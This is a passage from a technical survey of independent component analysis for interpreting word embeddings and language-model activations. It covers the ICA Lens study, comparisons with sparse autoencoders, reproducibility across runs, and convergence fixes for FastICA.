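| Varimax | 1.26 | 7% | 18% | 49% | 54% |
| ICA | 1.57 | 18% | 37% | 52% | 54% |

The four methods differ only by a rotation, which leaves the distance between any two words unchanged, so ICA's higher intrusion score must come from its choice of top words. But part of this advantage may come from ICA's preference for long tails. Suppose five words have nothing in common except a score of 20 on one axis, where the intruder scores 0. The other 299 axes each add about 2 to the squared distance between any two words, or 598 altogether. The five words are then about 24.5 apart and the intruder is about 31.6 from them, which gives a score of 1.29 even though the five words are not otherwise similar in meaning. The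 human test is better evidence of readability because it doesn't use distances in the same embedding.

Varimax's lower score is surprising because varimax is a form of ICA when the data is whitened and has long tails. The gap could arise because the paper's FastICA uses the log-cosh contrast instead of kurtosis, but the paper does not test this.

In the analogy test, all the methods give the same result when all 300 scores per word are used, because rotations do not change inner products. With only ten scores per word, ICA solves twice as many analogies as varimax and almost three times as many as PCA. Its advantage is greatest for topics such as geography. For capitals of well-known countries, one score per word solves 57% of the analogies, ten solve 90%, and the full vectors solve 97%. For turning adjectives into adverbs, ten scores solve only 2% and the full vectors 13%. Like the similarity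 ratings from the same paper, these results support the human test only indirectly.

### Splitting a similarity into parts

The same research group used ICA to explain why an embedding treats two words as similar. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2024), in *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings*, applied ICA to GloVe vectors and scaled each word's list of scores to length 1. The cosine similarity of words a and b is then

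cos(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₃₀₀b₃₀₀,

where a₁ is the scaled score of word a on the first component, and so on. Each product is the contribution of one component.

For "ultraviolet" and "light", the products of the two words' scores on each component add up to 0.485. The words score 0.535 and 0.554 on a component for the spectrum, which contributes 0.535 × 0.554 = 0.296, or 61% of the total. The next largest contributions come from components for chemistry (0.030), function words (0.022) and boxing (0.014). The boxing component probably contributes because of weight classes such as light heavyweight. PCA gives the same total but spreads it over many small products that are hard to interpret. Yamagiwa and colleagues also removed the component for "female" from the vector for "woman", which brought the word closer to "man" and "boy".

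This method explains the similarity of the centred and whitened vectors, which can differ from that of the original vectors because whitening changes angles, as the stretch in the toy model did. An analyst who wants to know why a search engine matched two documents therefore has to check whether the engine whitens its embeddings.

### "Independent" components that depend on each other

If words about food are more likely than others to be about drink, the food and drink components can't be independent. Hyvärinen, Hoyer and Inki (2001), in *Topographic Independent Component Analysis*, observed that the components ICA estimates in practice are often "not at all independent". They proposed using the remaining dependence to arrange the components on a map, with related ones close together.

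In *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024) measured this dependence in 300-dimensional word vectors. For components i and j, they averaged the product of each word's squared scores over all words. Since each component has variance 1, this average, E[sᵢ²sⱼ²], is 1 if the components are independent and higher if words with large scores on one tend to have large scores on the other.

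| Top words of the two components | E[sᵢ²sⱼ²] |
|---|---|
| "dna", "proteins" and "acid", "hydrogen" | 2.32 |
| "rabbi", "talmud" and "judah", "israelites" | 1.98 |
| "dishes", "sauce" and "beer", "ale" | 1.93 |
| "dishes", "sauce" and "statesman", "astronomer" | 0.99 |

Words that belong to both topics cause much of the dependence. For the first pair, the largest contributions come from biochemical terms such as "ribose" and "deoxyribose". Oyama and colleagues also checked whether dependent components are generally related in meaning. For each of 100 components, they had GPT-4o mini judge whether its top words were closer to the top words of its most dependent partner or to those of a component with little dependence on it. The model chose the dependent partner 69% of the time and the other component 27% of the time. When they used the fifth most dependent partner instead, the figures were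 56.5% and 40.5%.

The dependence between components is useful for organizing a long list of them. *Axis Tour* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2024), for example, reorders the axes so that neighbouring ones have related meanings. But Comon's theorem assumes independent sources, so it doesn't guarantee that these axes are the only correct ones. They may still be directions where non-Gaussianity clearly peaks, and whether they recur is an empirical question.

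Some axes have no topic. The top words of one axis in Oyama and colleagues' analysis were "s", "and", "was", "in" and "by", and words that occurred more often in the training text scored higher on it. A person can easily name this axis, but it reflects word frequency and carries little information about meaning.

### Components of language models

In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) moved from word vectors to three language models: GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base. For each layer, they collected residual-stream vectors at a million token positions and fitted ICA with changes that helped it converge. They also fitted ICA to the models' token embeddings.

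They first compared the excess kurtosis of ICA's directions with that of random directions and of the directions in public SAE dictionaries. Random directions were close to Gaussian in every model, SAE directions were less Gaussian, and ICA's were the least Gaussian. ICA's result mainly shows that the fit worked, since the algorithm searches for non-Gaussian directions. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs weren't trained to maximize kurtosis. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SAEs, because it uses ICA's reading directions but takes the SAE directions from the decoder, which writes features back into the embedding.

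Liu and Han drew 50 converged components at random from each model to find out whether people could interpret them. For each component, an expert annotator looked at the text where it had its largest scores and proposed a label. The annotator then wrote prompts that should activate the component and similar ones that should not, and revised the label until it fitted.

| Model | High confidence | Medium | Low | No clear label |
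|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 44 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B Base | 40 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Total | 127 | 8 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 150 components, 142 received a label. The prompts show why many of the labels are convincing. One component of GPT-2 Small, labelled "After", scored −22.4 at the word "after" in a sentence about playing outside after finishing homework, but only −1.0 with "when" in its place. Another component, labelled "Gaming language", scored 21.5 on advice about when to fight a dragon, but 0.2 on a sentence with the same structure about leaving a dinner.

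A second expert then used new prompts to audit the 127 high-confidence labels, and judged 121 supported and 6 partially supported. The auditor also made many labels more precise. For example, "Scientific research, Citation" became "scientific reference-title final period", because the component responds to the full stop after the title of a cited work. An analyst relying on the first label would have expected high scores throughout a scientific text.

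These results are strong evidence that people can describe most ICA components well enough to predict new scores. They don't show that ICA components are easier to describe than PCA axes, random directions or SAE features, because Liu and Han did not have annotators label those by the same procedure. The second expert saw the first expert's label before testing it, which may have made agreement more likely.

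Components seem easier to interpret the further they are from Gaussian. Of the 150 components in Liu and Han's list, ten have an excess kurtosis of 1.2 or less. Six of these have no clear label, three have a low-confidence label and only one has a high-confidence label. Nearly Gaussian axes are also the hardest to estimate accurately from a sample of data.

### How much text a component needs

Many of the labels are less impressive than one might expect from the total. Fifty-four components respond mainly to a particular word or punctuation mark, and another 11 to a word's form, such as its first letter. Some directions should carry this information because a language model has to represent the current token. Components that depend on earlier text are more interesting, and Liu and Han developed a measure to find them.

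The effective receptive field (ERF) is the number of tokens the model needs as input for a component to respond as it did in the full text. To calculate it, Liu and Han take examples in which the component has a large score. They give the model only the last token, then the last two, and so on up to 11. They stop when the component is again among the 15 with the largest scores and has its original sign. The ERF is the average number of tokens needed across the examples, counting 11 for any example in which the component never meets both conditions.

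The "After" component has an ERF of 1, since the word alone is enough to activate it. A Gemma component that responds when the text refers back to one of two alternatives has an ERF of 8.6. Most components in early layers have a small ERF, and later layers have more components that need context. The components with the largest ERFs are often most common in the middle layers.

Components with higher kurtosis tend to have smaller ERFs, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 in the three models. This is partly why high-kurtosis components are easier to name. If a component responds to a single word, its top examples all contain that word, but if it responds to something several sentences earlier, the reason may not be visible near the highlighted token. An analyst who looks only at the highest-kurtosis components will therefore see many word detectors and may miss components that track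 context.

### Four banks

Liu and Han also examined how components work together in a paragraph that uses "bank" four times, twice for the financial institution and twice for the edge of a river. In GPT-2 Small's token embeddings, all four have identical scores because the token is the same. Their scores differ in later layers.

| Text just before "bank" | Intended meaning | Some of the strongest components in later layers |
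|---|---|---|
| "stopped at the" | Financial | Financial, Investment, Department |
| "sitting on the grassy" | River | Water, Body Movement, Area or Field |
| "first a" | Financial | Financial, Investment, Department |
| "then a" | River | Financial, Investment, Department |

The apparent mistake in the last row arises because the model processes text from left to right. When it reaches the fourth "bank", it has just processed a phrase about counters, accounts and vaults, and the words that identify the riverbank come later. Each "bank" has its own mixture of components for topics, grammar and position in the text, and no single component separates the financial meaning from the river meaning.

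The token embeddings of Qwen show a similar mixture for "king" and "queen". Both have large scores on a component for royalty, as the toy model suggests. "Queen" also has large scores on a component for women and one for the letter Q. "King" has a large score on a component for the letter K, but no component for men is among its five largest. Subtracting one vector from the other combines all these differences, so the result is not a pure gender direction.

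### Predicting and removing concepts

A readable component is more useful if it also contains most of the information about a concept. Liu and Han tested this with SAEBench, a set of tests that other researchers designed for SAEs. In the sparse probing test, the task might be to recognize news articles about world affairs. The test selects the k components or features whose average values differ most between these articles and others, trains a linear classifier on them, and measures its accuracy on new articles.

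ICA's accuracy was close to that of public SAEs in all three models and consistently higher than PCA's. On one layer of Gemma, ICA also did better than SAEs with smaller dictionaries. Because one side of a component may be more useful than the other, Liu and Han let the classifier choose the positive and negative sides separately.

Targeted probe perturbation tests features by changing the embeddings. It first trains a classifier for each class of text, then sets the features most closely associated with one class to zero and measures how each classifier's performance changes. Ideally, the classifier for that class gets much worse and the others hardly change. ICA did better than public SAEs when a small or medium number of features were removed, but the SAEs matched or beat it when the number was large.

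ICA's lead is limited evidence for two reasons. First, one component can hold much more of an embedding than one SAE feature. Removing 50 components takes away 6.5% of a full set of 768, the number of dimensions in GPT-2 Small, while removing 50 features takes away less than 0.2% of a dictionary of 30,000. Second, the test is sensitive to its settings, and Liu and Han cite a 2026 audit in which David Chanin warns against relying on it alone. They therefore treat the result as one piece of evidence among several.

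### How ICA compares with sparse autoencoders

If ICA and SAEs found the same directions, ICA would be enough for many purposes, and it takes less compute. Liu and Han compared the writing direction of each ICA component with all the SAE directions in the same layer and recorded the highest absolute cosine similarity. Most values were moderate. In a sample from GPT-2 Small, they ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with 0.44 for the "After" component. The best match among 30,000 random directions in 768 dimensions would be about 0.15, so 0.44 is well above chance, while a component at 0.10 has no corresponding SAE direction.

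Cosine similarity depends on the model's raw coordinates, so comparing the responses is useful too. The SAE feature nearest to the "After" component was the most active in the dictionary at the token where that component had its largest score. When a component had a very low cosine similarity to its nearest feature, that feature was usually inactive. The two methods differ in how long their responses last. In a sentence about a visit to the bank, SAE features mostly responded to single tokens, but one ICA component stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash".

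The comparison also raised doubts about some labels for SAE features. A public website describes one Gemma feature as "positive affirmations and encouragement", but its nearest ICA component has the label "Female-centered narrative". Liu and Han found that the SAE feature had a value of 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's interests, 77 when they made the subject male, and 41 when they also changed the interests to ones such as cars and football. They conclude that the feature is closer to a gendered narrative than to encouragement. Changing the interests lowered the value more than changing the gender did, so even that description may be too simple.

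Early SAE research was less favourable to ICA. Liu and Han summarise it as finding SAE features more interpretable than individual neurons or the directions found by classical methods. In one of these papers, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues used a standard FastICA program as a baseline. This program often fails to converge on the raw activations of language models, so the baseline may have been weaker than it needed to be.

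The studies also measured different things. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues used automated interpretability scores, for which a language model tries to explain a feature from examples, and found that features with higher kurtosis tended to score higher. If Liu and Han are right that such features are easy to explain because they respond to local patterns, automated scoring disadvantages components that depend on long contexts. Human annotators who have time to write test prompts can handle these components better.

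The two conclusions are compatible, since most ICA components can be readable even if SAE features are more readable. To find out which explanation matters most, someone would have to score the newer ICA components with the older automated method, or have annotators label ICA components and SAE features without knowing which is which.

### From a readable axis to a claim about the model

ICA uses only the embeddings, not the weights that process them, so it can find an axis that the model does not use. In the toy model, the next layer did not use royalty, but ICA could still recover the royalty axis from suitable data, and anyone could name it. The classifiers in sparse probing have the same limitation, because they show that information is present but not that later layers use it. Targeted probe perturbation changes the embedding but measures the effect with classifiers that the researchers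 trained. A more direct test would remove a component and measure how the model's own predictions change.

A label usually describes only one side of a component. In Liu and Han's random sample, annotators labelled the side with the single largest score. If a component has high positive scores for food words, a negative score may mean only that a word is slightly further from food than average, or the negative side may have an unrelated meaning of its own. An analyst who reverses the direction to suppress a concept could therefore introduce something else.

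ICA finds at most one component per dimension, so it gives 768 components for GPT-2 Small, compared with roughly 30,000 features in a public SAE. Many concepts therefore probably appear only as combinations of components, as the meanings of "bank" do. Liu and Han recommend ICA for a quick first look at a model and SAEs for a more detailed inventory.

All three language models are small by current standards. GPT-2 Small dates from 2019 and has about 124 million parameters, and the other two have around two billion. Larger models have wider residual streams, so ICA could return more components, but the search would be harder and require more data. The high share of readable components in the small models is a good reason to try ICA on larger ones, but we can't predict from it what share we would find there.

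## Does ICA give the same axes when it is run again on the same embeddings?

Even when the model and its saved embeddings stay fixed, the axes ICA returns can depend on several choices. FastICA starts from a random rotation, usually set by a seed. The analyst also chooses a sample of inputs, a number of components and a way of scaling the embeddings. Changing only the seed tests whether the search finds the same axes again. Changing the sample is a harder test, because the least Gaussian directions differ slightly between samples even if the search is perfect. Changing the number of components or the scaling alters the data that ICA analyzes, so we should expect some axes to change.

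### Pairing the components of two runs

ICA determines its components only up to order and sign, so component 12 of one run may reappear as component 407 of the next with every score negated. To find such pairs, the analyst computes the absolute correlation between the scores of each component in one run and each component in the other. For GPT-2 Small, this gives a 768 × 768 similarity matrix. A reading map applies to any embedding, so if the runs used different samples, the analyst can use both runs' maps to score a third set of inputs.

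The components then have to be matched one to one so that their total similarity is as large as possible. Taking the largest correlation first doesn't always achieve this. Suppose component 1 has a correlation of 0.60 with component a of the other run and 0.55 with b, while component 2 has 0.55 with a and 0.10 with b. Pairing 1 with a leaves 2 with b, for an average of 0.35. The opposite pairing gives 0.55. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing efficiently, even for thousands of components. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average over the matched pairs:

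MCC = (1/m) Σᵢ |corr(sᵢ, s′_π(i))|,

where m is the number of components and π(i) is the partner of component i. It equals 1 if the two runs agree up to a signed permutation. Because it is an average, an MCC of 0.7 could mean that every pair has a correlation of 0.7, or that 70% of the components are identical and the rest are unrelated. The full list of matched correlations is more informative.

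When both runs use the same whitened embeddings z and keep all the dimensions, their scores are Wz and W′z, and the matrix of correlations is WW′ᵀ. This matrix is a rotation or reflection, so the squared correlations in each row add up to 1. A component whose best match has a correlation of only 0.71 is therefore still present in the second run but spread over several components. If it has a correlation of 0.71 with each of two components, a pair of axes has turned by 45 degrees between the runs.

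The MCC can be high even when some pairs of axes are arbitrary. Suppose the data determine a plane but not the two axes within it, so that each run returns a random pair. After matching, the axes from two runs have a correlation of 0.90 on average and never less than 0.71.

Agreement between runs is also uninformative if the runs had the same starting point. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found this problem in earlier tests of archetypal SAEs, whose directions are weighted averages of representative data points. Every run had started from the same representative points, so the dictionaries were identical before training. When Brzozowski and Chung used different random starts, the average distance between archetypal dictionaries (one minus the cosine similarity to the nearest direction) ended at about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for an ordinary SAE. An analyst can make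 the same mistake with ICA by leaving a fixed seed in the script.

Brzozowski and Chung also warn against comparing directions by cosine similarity before centring the data. In a small language model, the average similarity between pairs of representative points fell from 0.362 to 0.002 after they subtracted the mean. Correlations between component scores avoid this problem because calculating a correlation includes subtracting the mean.

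### How high a correlation can be by chance

Two unrelated sets of scores usually have a nonzero correlation by chance, typically about 1/√n in size across n inputs. Matching tends to select the largest of many such chance correlations. With 768 candidates, the largest absolute correlation averages about 0.33 on 100 inputs and 0.034 on 10,000. For m candidates, an upper bound on this average is √(2 ln(2m)/n), which gives 0.38 and 0.04 here. A matched correlation of 0.3 is therefore unremarkable on 100 inputs but strong evidence of a relationship on 10,000.

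These figures assume that scores don't have long tails, but ICA looks for components whose scores do. For example, the "After" component of GPT-2 Small has an excess kurtosis of 298. If a single token out of 10,000 lies 50 standard deviations from the mean on two otherwise unrelated components, it adds 50 × 50/10,000 = 0.25 to their correlation. This is unlikely for any one pair of components, but with 589,824 pairs it could happen for some.

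A permutation test accounts for the tails. The analyst shuffles the inputs in one run, so that the scores for one token are compared with those for another, and repeats the whole matching. Doing this a thousand times shows how high the MCC gets when the two sets of scores are unrelated. Each input's scores must stay together during the shuffle to preserve the relations among the components. Tokens from the same document resemble each other, so it is safer to shuffle whole documents.

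When ICA is run again on the same embeddings, the natural baseline is randomly rotated axes rather than shuffled inputs. Two random rotations of the same whitened data have a best match of about 0.12 on average with 768 dimensions and about 0.4 with 32 components, however many inputs the analyst uses.

*Invariant Atoms* (Ahtesham and Zhong, 2026) reports baselines of this kind for a different method, which learns 256 directions that respond to changes in a sentence's meaning but not its wording. Ahtesham and Zhong trained it five times on each of seven language models and matched the directions across runs with the Hungarian algorithm. The average cosine similarity between matched directions was 0.66 to 0.77, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for random directions. All five runs started from the same PCA axes, but the learned directions had similarities of 0.29 to 0.34 with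 those axes. Staying near the starting point therefore doesn't fully explain the agreement, although Ahtesham and Zhong acknowledge that independent starts might have led to different directions.

### Icasso: clustering the components of many runs

Matching compares two runs at a time. Icasso, a method that Himberg, Hyvärinen and Esposito developed for brain scans in 2004, combines many runs. It fits ICA repeatedly, pools all the components, and computes the absolute correlation between every pair from different runs. It then starts with each component in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until a chosen number of clusters remain. A component that ICA finds every time should produce a tight cluster with one member from each run.

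The quality index of a cluster is the average similarity among its members minus their average similarity to all the components outside it. *Exploring Intra and Inter-language Consistency in Embeddings with ICA* (Li, Matsuda and Yanaka, 2024) uses a formula in which the first average includes each member's similarity of 1 to itself. Suppose a cluster has ten members, one per run, and the components outside it are unrelated to them. If every pair of members has a correlation of 0.9, the index is (10 + 90 × 0.9)/100 = 0.91. If six members are identical and the other four are identical to each other but unrelated to the six, the index is (36 + 16)/100 = 0.52.

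A cluster with a single member also scores close to 1, because within the cluster that member is compared only with itself. An analyst should therefore check how many runs contributed to a cluster before calling it reliable.

Li and colleagues applied Icasso to 300-dimensional FastText vectors for 50,000 words each in English, Japanese and Chinese. For each language, they ran ICA ten times and grouped the resulting 3,000 components into 300 clusters. The quality index dropped clearly below 0.8, so they treated clusters with an index above that value as reliable.

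| Language | Clusters above 0.8, out of 300 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 118 | 39% |
| Chinese | 104 | 35% |
| Japanese | 64 | 21% |

In every language, fewer than half of the clusters passed, even though the word vectors were the same in every run. In English, 182 clusters fell below the threshold. Some may represent nearly Gaussian directions, which the data barely constrain. Others may be groups of axes that rotate among themselves from run to run, or the result of searches that stopped too early. The index alone can't distinguish these possibilities, but the squared correlations between runs could identify the rotating groups.

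It is not clear why English did best. Li and colleagues suggest that it did so because it was the source language of the dictionary from which they took words common to all three languages. But the dictionary supplied only 6,903 of the 50,000 words, and the rest came from frequency lists. Differences in the text used to train the vectors seem at least as plausible an explanation.

The test also varies only the starting point. All ten runs used the same words, so a cluster above 0.8 might not reappear with a different sample. An analyst could test both kinds of variation at once by drawing a new sample of words for each run and scoring one common list with each run's reading map. Li and colleagues also tried ICA on contextual embeddings from BERT, an early transformer model, but it did not converge, which they attribute mainly to having too little data. They used the reliable word components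 to look for axes shared across languages.

### Eight starting points and one strong component

*Structure Retention in Embedding Spaces as a Predictor of Benchmark Performance* reports a more favourable result for a much easier target. Its researchers fitted 32 components to embeddings of English sentences and their translations, then looked for the component on which each sentence differed most from its translation. They call this component the peak, and it should track language.

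They fitted ICA from eight starting points to each of the 40 combinations of four embedding models and ten language pairs. To compare the fits, they correlated the peak's row in one unmixing matrix (our reading map R) with its row in another. The peak was stable in 36 of the 40 combinations: all ten language pairs in both LaBSE and multilingual-e5-large, nine in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, and seven in bge-m3.

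In one of the exceptions, Ukrainian in bge-m3, six of the eight runs found the same peak, and the other two matched only each other. Those two would probably not have agreed if the search had simply failed. ICA may have two good solutions for these embeddings, with the starting point determining which one it reaches. Or two components may separate the languages almost equally well, so that small differences between runs change which one ranks first. An analyst who ran ICA only once would have seen a clear language component in either case, with no sign of the alternative.

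The researchers also used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to measure how strongly the difference between sentences and translations was concentrated in a few components. Its standard deviation across the eight runs was less than 1% of its average in every combination except Finnish in Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. This was true even in the Ukrainian case, which shows that a summary statistic can stay almost constant when the underlying axis changes between runs.

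These results are close to a best case for ICA. Half of the inputs are in one language and half in the other, so the values along an axis that separates them form two equal groups. If the groups are tight, the axis's excess kurtosis approaches −2, the lowest possible value. The researchers also chose models and data with a clear peak, because they needed one to test its stability. The peak's stability is therefore little evidence about the other 31 components, many of which may be much weaker.

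The number of components made a larger difference. In preliminary experiments, fits with many components either failed to converge or produced no peak, which the researchers attribute to small and homogeneous datasets. They also tested whether models with a more pronounced peak did better on benchmarks. For science questions in English, the rank correlation between the Gini coefficient and benchmark performance was 0.81 with 32 components and 0.73 with 64. For Bulgarian web questions, the correlation changed sign, from 0.29 with 32 components to −0.48 with 64.

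### Getting FastICA to converge on a language model

If ICA stops before its directions have settled, the resulting axes depend on when it stopped. Standard FastICA failed on most layers of GPT-2 Small's residual stream, so Liu and Han changed the procedure in three ways.

Before centring and whitening, they divide each embedding by its length, which prevents a few tokens with enormous values from dominating the fit.

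Liu and Han also change the stopping rule. FastICA normally stops only when every component's direction changed by less than a threshold in the last update. Liu and Han use a threshold of 0.0001, which is a turn of about 0.8 degrees if change is measured as one minus the absolute cosine similarity of the old and new directions, as in common implementations. Under this rule, one oscillating direction among 768 components can cause the whole layer to be rejected. When a layer fails this rule, Liu and Han still accept it if at least 95% of its components are below the threshold. They keep the remaining components, up to 38 in GPT-2 Small, but mark them as unstable and avoid relying on them for claims that depend on convergence.

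If a layer still fails, as a last resort they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16. Halving can change even the components that had already settled, because the new search takes place in a smaller space.

The table gives the number of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers that passed before any reduction in the number of components.

| Token positions | Raw, strict rule | Normalized, strict rule | Raw, softer rule | Normalized, softer rule |
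|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 9 | 2 | 9 |
| 3,000 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 7 | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

With a million positions, normalization and the softer rule together raised the number of accepted layers from 2 to 10 and cut total iterations from 3,492 to 2,741. Most of the improvement came from normalization, which alone was enough for eight layers to pass the strict rule.

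Normalization has drawbacks that these counts don't measure. When the analyst divides each embedding by its length before whitening, a stretch like the one in the toy model can change the component scores, although a rotation still can't. Normalizing also discards any information the model stores in an embedding's length, so the axes may differ from those of a fit to the raw embeddings even when both fits converge.

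### Convergence is not agreement

A direction has converged when it stops changing, but another run may converge to a different one. This probably happened in the Ukrainian example. Liu and Han's acceptance counts measure only whether the directions converged, so they don't tell us what share of the components would recur in another run.

The row for 1,000 positions shows the difference. Nine normalized layers passed the strict rule, more than with a million positions, even though 1,000 tokens are far too few to estimate 768 directions. After whitening, the squared length of an embedding averages 768, so a typical token scores √768, or about 28 standard deviations, on the direction that points straight at it. The squared scores of all 1,000 tokens must add up to 1,000, which leaves 232 for the other 999 tokens combined. The direction's excess kurtosis is at least 768²/1,000 − 3, or about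 587, even if the embeddings are pure Gaussian noise.

In a sample as small as 1,000 tokens, ICA can find very convincing peaks by singling out individual tokens. Another 1,000 tokens would have their own peaks, and there is no reason for the two sets of axes to match. With a million positions, a typical token accounts for less than a thousandth of the variance along its own direction, so this problem largely disappears.

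To find out whether a component is reproducible, an analyst has to fit ICA again, preferably on new inputs, because a settled component might not recur at all and one in the unsettled 5% might come out nearly the same each time.

### Do sparse autoencoders do better?

Researchers have studied the same problem more thoroughly in SAEs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Both had 32,768 features and saw the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so only the random seed differed. They matched the features twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once by the directions that read from the model and once by those that write back to it. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

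Only 42% of the features met this standard. For an SAE with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs raised the share of features with a match only slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

Features without a counterpart were less interpretable on average, but many were easy to describe. One SAE had a feature for definite articles and similar words in formal and legal text, and its description predicted its activity well. The feature matched to it in the other SAE responded to punctuation and short connecting words, and the two directions had a similarity of only 0.27. Someone looking only at the first SAE would have had no reason to suspect that the feature depended on the seed.

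Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on a layer of GPT-2, again changing only the seed. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active at a time. They found that 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did much less damage to the SAE's reconstruction of the embeddings and to the model's predictions.

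The unstable features changed direction from seed to seed, but together they occupied a similar part of the embedding space each time, so they were not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 of the true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in one plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time. They also found the plane but divided it up differently in each run, so a feature from the plane had only about a 25% chance of reappearing.

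This resembles what happens to ICA when the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. But the evidence from GPT-2 is weaker than that from the artificial example, because the space of unstable features was large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, was about 60% of the total. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the variance of randomly oriented features, so some overlap between seeds is inevitable.

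Stability also depends on the type of SAE. Paulo and Belrose found that older SAEs, which penalize activity, were more stable than TopK SAEs, which allow only a fixed number of active features. Gerasimov and colleagues also found this. With roughly equal numbers of active features, 0.3% of the older type's features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK, but the older type explained less of the variance in the embeddings (83% versus 89%). Brzozowski and Chung point out that Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent, so the ranking may depend on the settings.

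Paulo and Belrose found that the share of features that recur falls as the dictionary grows. However, many features in a small dictionary also appear in larger ones. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) trained SAEs of different sizes on two large embedding models. About 70% of the features in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in every larger one they trained, up to 131,072 features. They argue that a growing dictionary keeps the most common features and adds rarer ones.

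Both findings can be true because the percentages have different denominators. Seventy percent of 4,096 is about 2,900 features, which is 2% of the largest dictionary. A small set of common features could therefore appear in every SAE even if most features in a large dictionary depend on the seed.

The 39% of English ICA clusters that passed Icasso's threshold isn't comparable to the 42% of SAE features that recurred on Pythia. The ICA figure is based on correlations between scores on static word vectors across ten runs, while the SAE figure is based on cosine similarities between directions in a transformer across two runs. Liu and Han tested ICA and SAEs on the same language models, but they compared the two methods with each other and didn't compare repeated runs of either one. The two SAE seed studies tested only SAEs.

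A fair test would fit both methods several times, first to the same activations with independent seeds and then to activations from new samples of text. It would match the scores across runs on held-out tokens and compare the results with a chance baseline for each method, since 32,768 dictionary features allow many more accidental matches than 768 components. It would also report how much of the embedding the recurring features explain, because a method could look stable by returning only the few directions that are easiest to find.

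## What does theory predict for two trainings of the same model?

Suppose we train the same model twice, so that each input has an embedding x in the first copy and x′ in the second. In the simplest case x′ = Mx, where M is an invertible matrix that is the same for every input. A short calculation shows that ICA should then give both copies the same component scores, even though the corresponding directions can look unrelated. It is harder to say when two real trainings differ only by such a matrix, and the theorems on that question depend on conditions that often fail in practice.

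### How directions and scores change

If both sets of embeddings are centred, x′ = Mx, so adding a writing direction d to x adds Md to x′. The concept's writing direction in the second copy is therefore Md. Its reading direction r′ must give every input the same score that r gives it in the first copy, so r′ᵀMx = rᵀx for all x. This requires r′ = M⁻ᵀr, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M⁻¹. For a rotation or reflection, M⁻ᵀ equals M, so M transforms both directions in the same way. For other matrices, the two directions generally change differently.

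We still have to show that ICA finds the new directions. Let C be the covariance matrix of the first copy's embeddings and K its whitening matrix, so KCKᵀ is the identity matrix I. The second copy has the covariance matrix C′ = MCMᵀ and a whitening matrix K′ of its own. The whitened embeddings are z = Kx and z′ = K′x′, so z′ = Qz with Q = K′MK⁻¹. Since K⁻¹K⁻ᵀ = C,

QQᵀ = K′MCMᵀK′ᵀ = K′C′K′ᵀ = I.

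Q is therefore a rotation or reflection, whatever M was.

For any unit vector w in the first copy's whitened space, Qw gives every input the same score in the second copy as w gives it in the first, since (Qw)ᵀQz = wᵀz. Each peak of non-Gaussianity in one copy therefore has a counterpart in the other. If ICA finds corresponding peaks in both copies, the reading maps are related by R′ = PRM⁻¹ and the writing maps by D′ = MDPᵀ, where P is a signed permutation.

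This proof assumes that ICA finds the same distinct peaks in both copies, but the components need not be independent. It also assumes that the analyst keeps all the dimensions. M can change which directions have the least variance, so dropping those directions could remove different information from each copy.

### Two small examples

In the toy model, "king" is at (2, 1) and "queen" at (2, −1), with royalty on the first axis and gender on the second. The table shows two possible second copies. In one, M rotates the plane by 90 degrees, which sends (a, b) to (−b, a). In the other, M has rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), which sends (a, b) to (2a + b, b).

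| | First copy | Rotated copy | Copy with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "king" | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (5, 1) |
| "queen" | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (3, −1) |
| Writing direction, royalty | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (2, 0) |
| Writing direction, gender | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Reading direction, royalty | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) |
| Reading direction, gender | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
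| Royalty and gender scores of "king" | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Royalty and gender scores of "queen" | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 | 2 and −1 |

After the rotation, royalty has the direction that gender had in the first copy. Matching directions by absolute cosine similarity would pair royalty with gender and gender with royalty, both with a similarity of 1, while the correct pairs would have a similarity of 0. Comparing the words' scores avoids this mistake because each word has the same royalty score in both copies.

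The other matrix changes the angle between the concepts. Their writing directions were perpendicular but become (2, 0) and (1, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 2/(2 × 1.41) = 0.71. The reading directions move apart, to a similarity of −0.71. An analyst who moved the royalty reading direction with M instead of M⁻ᵀ would get (2, 0) and score "king" at 10 and "queen" at 6, even though the words are equally royal.

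### When do two copies differ only by a matrix?

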